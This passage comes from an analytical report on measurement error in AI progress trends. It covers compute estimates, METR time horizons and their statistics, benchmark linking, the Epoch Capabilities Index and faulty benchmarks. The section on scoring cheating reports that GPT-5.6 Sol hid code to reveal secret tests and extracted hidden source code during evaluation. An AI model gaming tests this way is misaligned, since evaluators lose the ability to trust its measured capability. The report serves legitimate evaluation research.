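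The growth rate depends as much on the estimate for GPT-4.5 as on whether GPT-5 was smaller. The GPT series is also only one way to define the trend. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so by that measure compute grew less than 1.6x a year. Compute for the largest runs grew 5x a year over the same period. The two rates differ because the models with the most compute weren't always the best.

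Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch thought total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5.

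### Developers' unaudited figures

Sometimes a developer itself provides a number that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper bound is about nine times the lower, and the estimate also assumes that Anthropic and Epoch meant the same thing by training cost.

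Developers also choose which figures to publish and when. If they publish more readily when a number looks good, the published numbers aren't a fair sample, even if they are all true. An unaudited figure leaves much the same problem as a missing one, because outsiders still have to make an assumption about records only the developer can see.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an example from outside compute. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

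Constant overrating could explain very little of that rise. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with, say, a tenth of the work it didn't lead, February's figure would have been at least 10%. Since it was under 1%, the same error rate in August could account for only about one percentage point of the 26. Drift in the ratings is harder to rule out, because a newer rater might be more generous, or the work might have changed so that it is harder to tell who led it. To check, outsiders would need to know which model rated each month's work and to have people rate a random sample from both months without knowing the dates.

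## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Training compute has a natural unit, even when developers don't disclose how much they used, but capability does not. Nobody can say exactly how 60% on one coding test compares with 40% on a harder one, and a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them master it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed using the working time a task takes people as the unit, and introduced the time horizon.

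### From attempts to a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds, 157 come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours, and five are long machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. Nearly all concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

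1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
2. METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it on each task about six to eight times. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail.
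3. Other programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores those.
4. METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and reads off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic one. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

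*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so *t* = *h*. At 80% it equals 1/4.

METR's estimate of *h* for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 12 hours. A slope of about 0.6 matches METR's results for that model, so the 80% horizon is

12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours.

The same curve gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. At 30 hours the prediction is still 37%, and METR has no tasks longer than that. So the data show fairly well the task length at which this model starts to have trouble, but not the length at which it fails almost all tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

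An AI with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, whereas METR's curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. METR therefore learns much less from another attempt at the same task than from a new task.

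### The bootstrap interval

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new sample by resampling the data already collected. METR picks task families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval.

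Resampling whole families matters because results on similar tasks are correlated. Treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty, as it would for the ten resistors calibrated against one standard. For the same reason, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR's intervals are wide. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that he had no idea whether the "true" value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a task suite that happens to be easy tends to be easy for all of them.

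Even so, the interval reflects only how much the result depends on which of METR's tasks happened to be in the suite. The bootstrap keeps the human times, the shape of the curve and the scoring decisions fixed, and it can't sample kinds of task that METR never wrote.

### The regularisation mistake

Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting code mistakenly applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to avoid fitting noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow.

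The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data determine the high part of its curve, and a shallower curve through that part falls to 50% at a longer task length. The data for a weak model determine the low part, because it fails most of the tasks, and a shallower curve through that part crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so it had inflated them by up to 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

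In an error budget, this counts as drift, because one unchanged line of code produced an error that grew with capability and so made the trend look steeper. An error of a quarter is only about a third of a doubling, which hardly matters over years of growth, but it could easily change the ranking of two recent models.

### An error budget for Claude Opus 4.6

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR note by Alexander Barry, looks for other choices that could matter as much as the mistake METR had fixed. Barry focused on Opus 4.6 because it then had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured. Its results depend most on assumptions, since few tasks are hard enough to constrain its curve.

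One such assumption is that success rates follow a logistic curve. The curve predicts nearly certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the log loss as failing one with a predicted rate of 50%. Minimising the loss therefore flattens the whole curve, which pushes the 50% horizon up.

Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve.

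Barry then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some capped the success rate just below 100%, some used curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, and some used no formula. These methods lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he left out one task family at a time and tested how well each method predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

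Leaving out public tasks changes the estimate for Opus 4.6 even more. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, including all five from RE-Bench, and developers could have trained on them. For most models, using only the private tasks raises or lowers the 50% horizon by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that gap comes from a few RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry therefore suspected that the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statement,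 but the other evidence supports it.

| Source of error | Effect on the 12-hour estimate | Result | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task selection | Often a factor of 2 either way | 6 to 24 hours | Yes |
| Curve shape | Up to 35% lower | 7.8 to 12 hours | No |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower | 7.2 hours | Partly |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower; 0 to 60% not excluded | 4.8 to 12 hours | No |
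| Treatment of cheating | Not estimated for this model | – | No |

The private-task entry is only partly a separate error. If models did not train on the public tasks, dropping those tasks just changes which tasks are sampled, which the bootstrap already accounts for. If models did train on them, the 40% is a bias that the bootstrap does not capture.

Adding these entries in quadrature would be wrong. All of them except task selection push the estimate down, so they don't cancel as random errors would. They also overlap. The shared slope lowers the estimate by about 30%, and correcting for noise in the human times lowers METR's standard estimate by 36%. But when Barry recalculated the noise correction with the shared slope, it lowered the estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Applying the 30% and 36% reductions in turn would give 5.4 hours.

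With noise corrections, his curves gave roughly 7 to 8 hours on the full suite and 5 to 5.5 hours on the private tasks. A careful summary for Opus 4.6 would therefore be 12 hours by METR's standard method, and more likely 5 to 8 hours under reasonable alternatives. The noise correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the errors in this table also affect the end of the trend more than the beginning.

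### Noise in the human times, and SIMEX

People vary a lot in how long they take to complete the same task. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.8. For experts' estimates of task length, the factor is about 4, and there are no repeated estimates to average.

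Random errors in measured task lengths can bias the result even if they go in both directions. Among many noisy measurements, the largest are usually too large, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR recorded. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes 12, a model that completes it gets credit for a task eight hours longer than the one it did. A simple remedy is to cap all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

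Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but anyone can add more:

1. Estimate how much noise the human times already contain.
2. Create 200 copies of the data with extra noise, refit the horizon on each, and repeat for several amounts of noise. Let λ be the amount added, where λ = 1 means as much again as the data already contain.
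3. Fit a curve to the results, such as (horizon with added noise) / (original horizon) = e^(*b*λ).
4. Follow the curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise would exactly cancel the original noise.

For Opus 4.6, the last step multiplies the horizon by 0.64, which turns 12 hours into 7 hours 38 minutes. Equivalently, the fitted curve rises by about 57% when the noise doubles. But individual copies at that noise level ranged from no increase to a 150% increase, so the average comes from widely scattered results.

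The SIMEX curve has data only where noise has been added. The answer comes from extending the curve below zero added noise, where the analyst has to assume that the same formula still holds. The result also depends on an estimate of the noise already in the data, and on what kind of noise it is.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains why the kind of noise in recorded task times matters. If a task has a true length and each person's time scatters around it, the noise is in the recorded times, and the longest of them are exaggerated on average. Statisticians call this classical error, and it is the kind SIMEX corrects. But if an expert writes "four hours" next to ten different tasks whose true lengths scatter around four hours, the scatter is in the true lengths instead. This is called Berkson error, and it does not exaggerate the longest recorded times on average.

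Zhao applied SIMEX to a statistic that measures agreement between repeated runs, rather than to the horizon, and found that the curve rises with added noise under both kinds of error, so a rising curve can't be used to tell which kind is present. In Zhao's Gaussian example with Berkson error, the estimate needed no correction, but SIMEX changed it by 5.5% or 9.9%, depending on the noise level. METR's suite may well contain both kinds of error because it mixes timed attempts with experts' estimates.

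Nobody can check the 36% correction with the data METR has. Timing more people on the long tasks would help more than a better extrapolation, because it would reduce the noise.

### What a tenfold rise means

All of Barry's logistic fits assume that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. But Nguyen and Fithian analysed the results of 26 AIs on all 228 tasks and found that the relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. One of their two statistical models, an item-response model, estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the AIs together from successes and failures. In this model, human time helps predict a task's difficulty but doesn't determine it.

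To test the models, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the curves are almost the same, so this reanalysis barely changes the error budget for Opus 4.6.

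If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AIs, a small improvement can move a model's time horizon from one end of that range to the other. Going from a horizon of 4 minutes to 15 is nearly two doublings on METR's chart, but the estimated chance of success changed much less than it did for other jumps, at every task length. A tenfold rise in the time horizon can therefore represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting point.

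Nguyen and Fithian then plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's chart (*R*² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method apparently measures ability well but sometimes converts it into the wrong number of minutes. The chart's steady rise still holds for ability on these tasks. Converting ability into human working time is less reliable, especially beyond 30 hours, where a new flat or steep stretch could begin without anyone knowing.

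### How should METR score a model that cheats?

One scoring decision mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than everything in the table did for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

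| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years.

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success exaggerates the model's ability, because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting the run as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Discarding such runs treats them as missing at random, which is doubtful if models cheat more on tasks they find hard. In this case, discarding them also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

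This is also a missing-data problem, so the approach suggested earlier for undisclosed training runs fits here too. Counting all the detected cheating as failures gives a lower bound, and counting it all as successes gives an upper bound. The analyst can report both. The lower bound is reliable only if the reviewers caught nearly all the cheating, because any cheating run they missed counts as a success.

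METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. That may be sensible for assessing risk, but because the judgement relied on the trend, an analyst can't use this model as evidence that the trend continued. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If cheating becomes more common in newer models, METR's standard rule will increasingly lower their measured horizons, and a change in behaviour will look like slower growth in capability.

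### Are the tasks and the testers representative?

Nathan Witkin argued that no statistical correction could fix the chart. In *Against the METR graph*, he objected to both the tasks and how METR timed people on them.

METR's tasks are neater than ordinary work. A program can score them, they involve no other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged these limits and rated how "messy" each task was. None of the models they tested in 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thought this should have been the headline result.

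The human times came from a small group of testers, recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. In the original suite, the 97 HCAST tasks had 286 successful attempts, or about three each. METR paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more, and its speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task. The testers also lacked context. On issues from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers. At those ratios, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for an engineer who knows the code.

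Witkin also correctly noted that METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times. His concern about leaked solutions has less support. He thought up to two-thirds of the original HCAST tasks carried some risk that models had seen them or their solutions, but Barry's comparison found little difference between public and private tasks for most models. That comparison can't detect leaks of tasks METR treats as private.

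METR hadn't commented when Witkin's article appeared. Kwa's note doesn't mention him, but it addresses many of the same points. Kwa agreed that people overstate the precision of time horizons, that top engineers would be faster than the testers, and that the tasks differ from real work in many ways. Some of METR's choices make the horizons shorter. An arithmetic mean of the human times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean METR uses, and counting failed attempts as evidence of a longer task would raise the time estimates too.

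He still defended the long-run slope, which a constant error in the human times wouldn't change. Witkin had already answered this argument, arguing that experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the error would grow with task length and exaggerate the trend.

METR's original tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If experts were no faster on the shortest tasks but ten times faster on the longest, with the advantage growing smoothly in between, the true span would be a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time would be a third longer. That is a sizeable error, but growth would still be exponential, so Witkin's conclusion that the chart is meaningless goes too far. The risk of error is greater for trends over short periods. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks lack timed attempts,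 so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The slope argument doesn't help with unrealistic tasks. Models may improve quickly on work that a program can grade, partly because developers can train on it, and slowly on everything else. Kwa reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. OpenAI found no correlation between price and the model's success rate on a set of freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect human effort, and Kwa didn't know why it wasn't correlated with success.

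Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) cites internal data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. If the companies measured task length consistently, these data are the most direct evidence against reading the chart as a measure of work in general. But the figures describe the companies' use of their own models, and outsiders can't audit the figures.

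METR has started to widen the suite with an update published in the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

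### What horizon curves cannot identify

People also use time horizons to draw conclusions about how models fail. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, with no fatal mistake so far, the hazard. Whether it rises, falls or stays constant during a task affects how well models might do on very long projects. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, first proposed that the hazard was constant, then concluded from the shape of METR's curves that it falls as a task goes on.

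Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't support that conclusion, because it compares different tasks. Suppose a model's chance of surviving halves every hour on half of all tasks, and every 16 hours on the rest. Average success falls by 27% over the first hour of task length but by under 5% between eight and nine hours, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. The overall curve makes it look as if the model becomes more reliable as it works, even though the hazard on each task is constant.

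Zhao proves that, under METR's formula, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve if the slope β is below 1. The slope for Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, so even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether its hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

Repeated runs provide some information that the curve lacks. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task have the same chance of both succeeding as one run of a similar two-hour task. The two short runs are more likely to both succeed if the hazard rises within a task, and less likely if it falls. Zhao compared these chances in METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, limited to tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear result.

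These findings come from a single-author preprint and depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must not change with length. Conclusions about what happens during a task also require assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. More runs on the existing tasks can't test that last assumption, because each task has only one length. Zhao suggests building tasks that evaluators can stop at several points, and running models repeatedly on each version.

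## Keeping scores comparable when tests change

Few AI tests stay useful for long. Epoch AI estimates that models master a typical benchmark in one to three years. METR's tasks are also getting too easy. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger suite but already acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. Test makers also have to replace questions that contain errors or have leaked into training data. Any capability record longer than a few years therefore joins several tests, and a bad join can look like a change in the pace of progress.

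### Linking METR's old and new suites

An analyst can link two tests by using models that took both. The simplest link is a straight line through their scores:

new score = *a* + *b* × old score

Time horizons are usually compared on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where one unit is one doubling. If a model's log horizon on the new test is *a* plus *b* times its log horizon on the old one, then *b* = 1 means that every horizon is multiplied by the same factor, which *a* determines (*a* = 1 doubles them all). This changes the levels but not the doubling time. If *b* is greater than 1, the new test stretches the differences between models, and progress looks faster.

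Costa fitted this line to seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its suite. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one, and the doubling time shrinks accordingly:

new doubling time = old doubling time / 1.206 = 0.83 × old doubling time

Changing the test suite would shorten a measured doubling time by about 17%, even with the same models and release dates. Based on the interval for the slope, the reduction could be between 2% and 28%.

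METR's own figures show a similar change. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1. Dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137, so the stretched scale could account for about 28 days of the 34-day drop. But over the full series since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both versions. If the slope of 1.206 applied to the whole record, it would have fallen to about 162 days. The stretch seems to be confined to recent models, and a line fitted to seven systems shouldn't be used far outside their range.

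The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) treats results from the new suite as confirmation that progress sped up from about 3.3-fold to tenfold growth a year. But the lower rate comes from the whole record on the old suite and the higher one from 2024 onwards on the new suite, so both the period and the tasks changed. For the same period, 2023 onwards, METR's doubling times imply growth of 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the change of tasks.

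A link shows how two tests differ but not which is right, so the newer figure isn't necessarily wrong. METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so version 1.1 may well measure strong models better.

The slope is also uncertain. It ranged from 1.126 to 1.275 when Costa left out one system at a time. The fitting method treats the old scores as exact, but random errors in them tend to flatten the line, so the true slope may be somewhat steeper.

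### The slope depends on the scale

Unlike time horizons, percentages have no obvious scale. Costa also linked MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems. He tried raw percentages, their logarithms, and two transformations that stretch the ends of the percentage range, the logit and the probit. The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the probit is a similar transformation based on the bell curve.

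The right-hand column of this table uses invented scores. One model gets 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, and another gets 90% and 77%.

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Slope in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Probit | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Percentage | 1.31 | 1.70 |
| Logarithm of percentage | 1.98 | 2.12 |

The same scores give different comparisons of MMLU-Pro and MMLU depending on the scale. On the logit scale, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder MMLU. On the percentage scale, it seems to spread the same models about 30% further apart than MMLU does, and on the logarithmic scale about twice as far.

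A straight line is a poor way to link percentage scores, because it can predict scores below 0 or above 100. In the invented example, it would convert 40% on the old test to −8% on the new one. Logit and probit scales avoid this problem, but Costa points out that that doesn't make either uniquely correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, answer options and reasoning demands, so it may not measure quite the same ability. Costa therefore treats this link as a stress test of the method, and an analyst who relies on such a link should report the slope on more than one scale.

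### How many common models does a link need?

The logit slope for MMLU-Pro has a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16. It includes 1, but that is weak evidence that the slope is 1, because six systems could easily miss a real difference. Statisticians describe this with power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. It depends on the standard error of the slope, which is roughly

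SE(*b*) = *s* / (*d* × √*n*)

where *n* is the number of common models, *d* the spread of their old scores and *s* their scatter around the line.

For the METR link, Costa's interval implies a standard error of 0.072. With only seven systems, a departure from 1 must be about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25, for the usual 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would therefore reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. The MMLU link has almost the same limit. At the observed departures, power was 63% for METR's suites and 6% for MMLU on the logit scale. The MMLU test was close to useless, because its power barely exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate.

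Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure would require about 31 common systems for the METR link and about 23 for the MMLU link, if the scatter and spread stayed the same. With 31 systems, the standard error for METR falls to about 0.034 and the required multiple falls to 2.9, so their product is about 0.10.

Under the formula, doubling the spread of the old scores reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of models, and it may require fewer test runs. An evaluator linking two suites should therefore include weak models as well as the newest ones, even if the weak models' results are of little interest otherwise.

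Open-weight models suit this purpose because anyone who keeps a copy can run the same model years later, whereas developers withdraw closed models. Costa recommends rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a test changes. METR has measured several, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 will also need such a link.

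### Joining dozens of benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends linking to many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It uses an item-response model, like the one Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, but treats each whole benchmark as a single item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

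score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but a model needs about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

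An invented example shows how a model tested on two benchmarks can place both on one scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first, which puts its capability 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the second, which puts its capability 10 points below. The second benchmark is therefore 20 points harder. Model B is tested only on the second and scores 50%, so it is 10 points more capable than A and should score about 88% on the first.

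Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end provide little information. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that capability grows.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the index's scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two index scores have no uncertainty, but any error in the raw gap between the models carries over to all the others. If chance made the raw gap 10% too wide, every other difference on the index would come out 9% too small, and so would the growth rate in points per year. The error wouldn't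 affect whether growth appeared to have sped up, because the earlier and later rates would shrink by the same factor.

An interval on the index is easier to judge when converted into months of progress. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the interval's width of 2.8 points equals about two and a half months of progress. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score can shift when other models or benchmarks are added, so an analyst should take all the scores for a trend from the same edition of the index.

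### Testing the index's assumptions

The ECI uses one number to describe a model's ability on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues checked whether one number is enough by comparing predicted and actual scores. The predictions were good for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where *R*² averaged 0.81. But several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

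*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single-ability model. But the data included human test-takers, who do well on puzzles that are hard for AI models and badly on science questions that are easy for them, so the comparison probably exaggerates how poorly one number describes AI models alone.

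Estimating more abilities also requires more data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the model produced one set of abilities only after its makers added assumptions, such as that new releases in an AI model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

A changing mix of benchmarks can distort a trend. If newer benchmarks test mostly agentic work and older ones mostly factual knowledge, the index gradually changes what it measures. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the model each time. The median growth rate barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.54 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% range from 0.43 to 0.64. This result is reassuring about the choice of benchmarks within their collection, but it is weak evidence about a systematic shift over time, because random removal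 leaves the old and new benchmarks in roughly the same proportions.

The index also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model, regardless of release date. Leaked questions would break this assumption by making the benchmark easier for newer models. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with scores from benchmarks they hadn't. The reported benchmarks gave scores 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large (the average p-value was 0.22), so this isn't clear evidence of training for the test. The comparison would also miss leaks that affected both groups equally. A more direct test would estimate each benchmark's difficulty separately for older and newer models and check whether it is lower for the newer ones.

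The spacing of the scale is harder to test. Epoch says that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do for IQ. The results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* support this objection. Under the paper's S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 99% takes far more capability than going from 50% to 59%, but under a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two steps are equal. The two models fit almost equally well (*R*² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the straight line), so the scores can't show which spacing is right.

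Important claims already depend on an index of this kind. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's version adds many internal benchmarks. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect these to the public data for the scores to be comparable with Epoch's. If the internal benchmarks stretched the upper part of the scale by 20%, about as much as METR's change of suite did, the true ratio would be 1.6. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the benchmarks are private.

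### Errors in the tests

Even a perfect link can't fix a test that marks correct answers wrong. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By the time Epoch released a new version on 12 June, the figure had risen to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

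The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts as reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But rankings can stay stable even when the measured distances between models are badly distorted. In the worst case, correct answers to all the faulty problems would be marked wrong. A model able to solve half the problems would then score 29%, and one able to solve 90% would score 52%. On the logit scale, the measured gap between them would be less than half the true gap.

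An error like this hides more progress as models improve, and correcting it makes scores jump. The remedy is to run older models on the corrected version, as Epoch did for some of them, and never to mix scores from the two versions.

SWE-bench Verified has had errors in both directions. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a checked set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published another audit, this time of 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty.

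OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Bad tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. A model that has memorized the original programmer's fix can pass a faulty test that a correct but different solution would fail. Later gains on the benchmark could therefore come partly from memory. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* since September 2026.

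### Two scores for one model on one day

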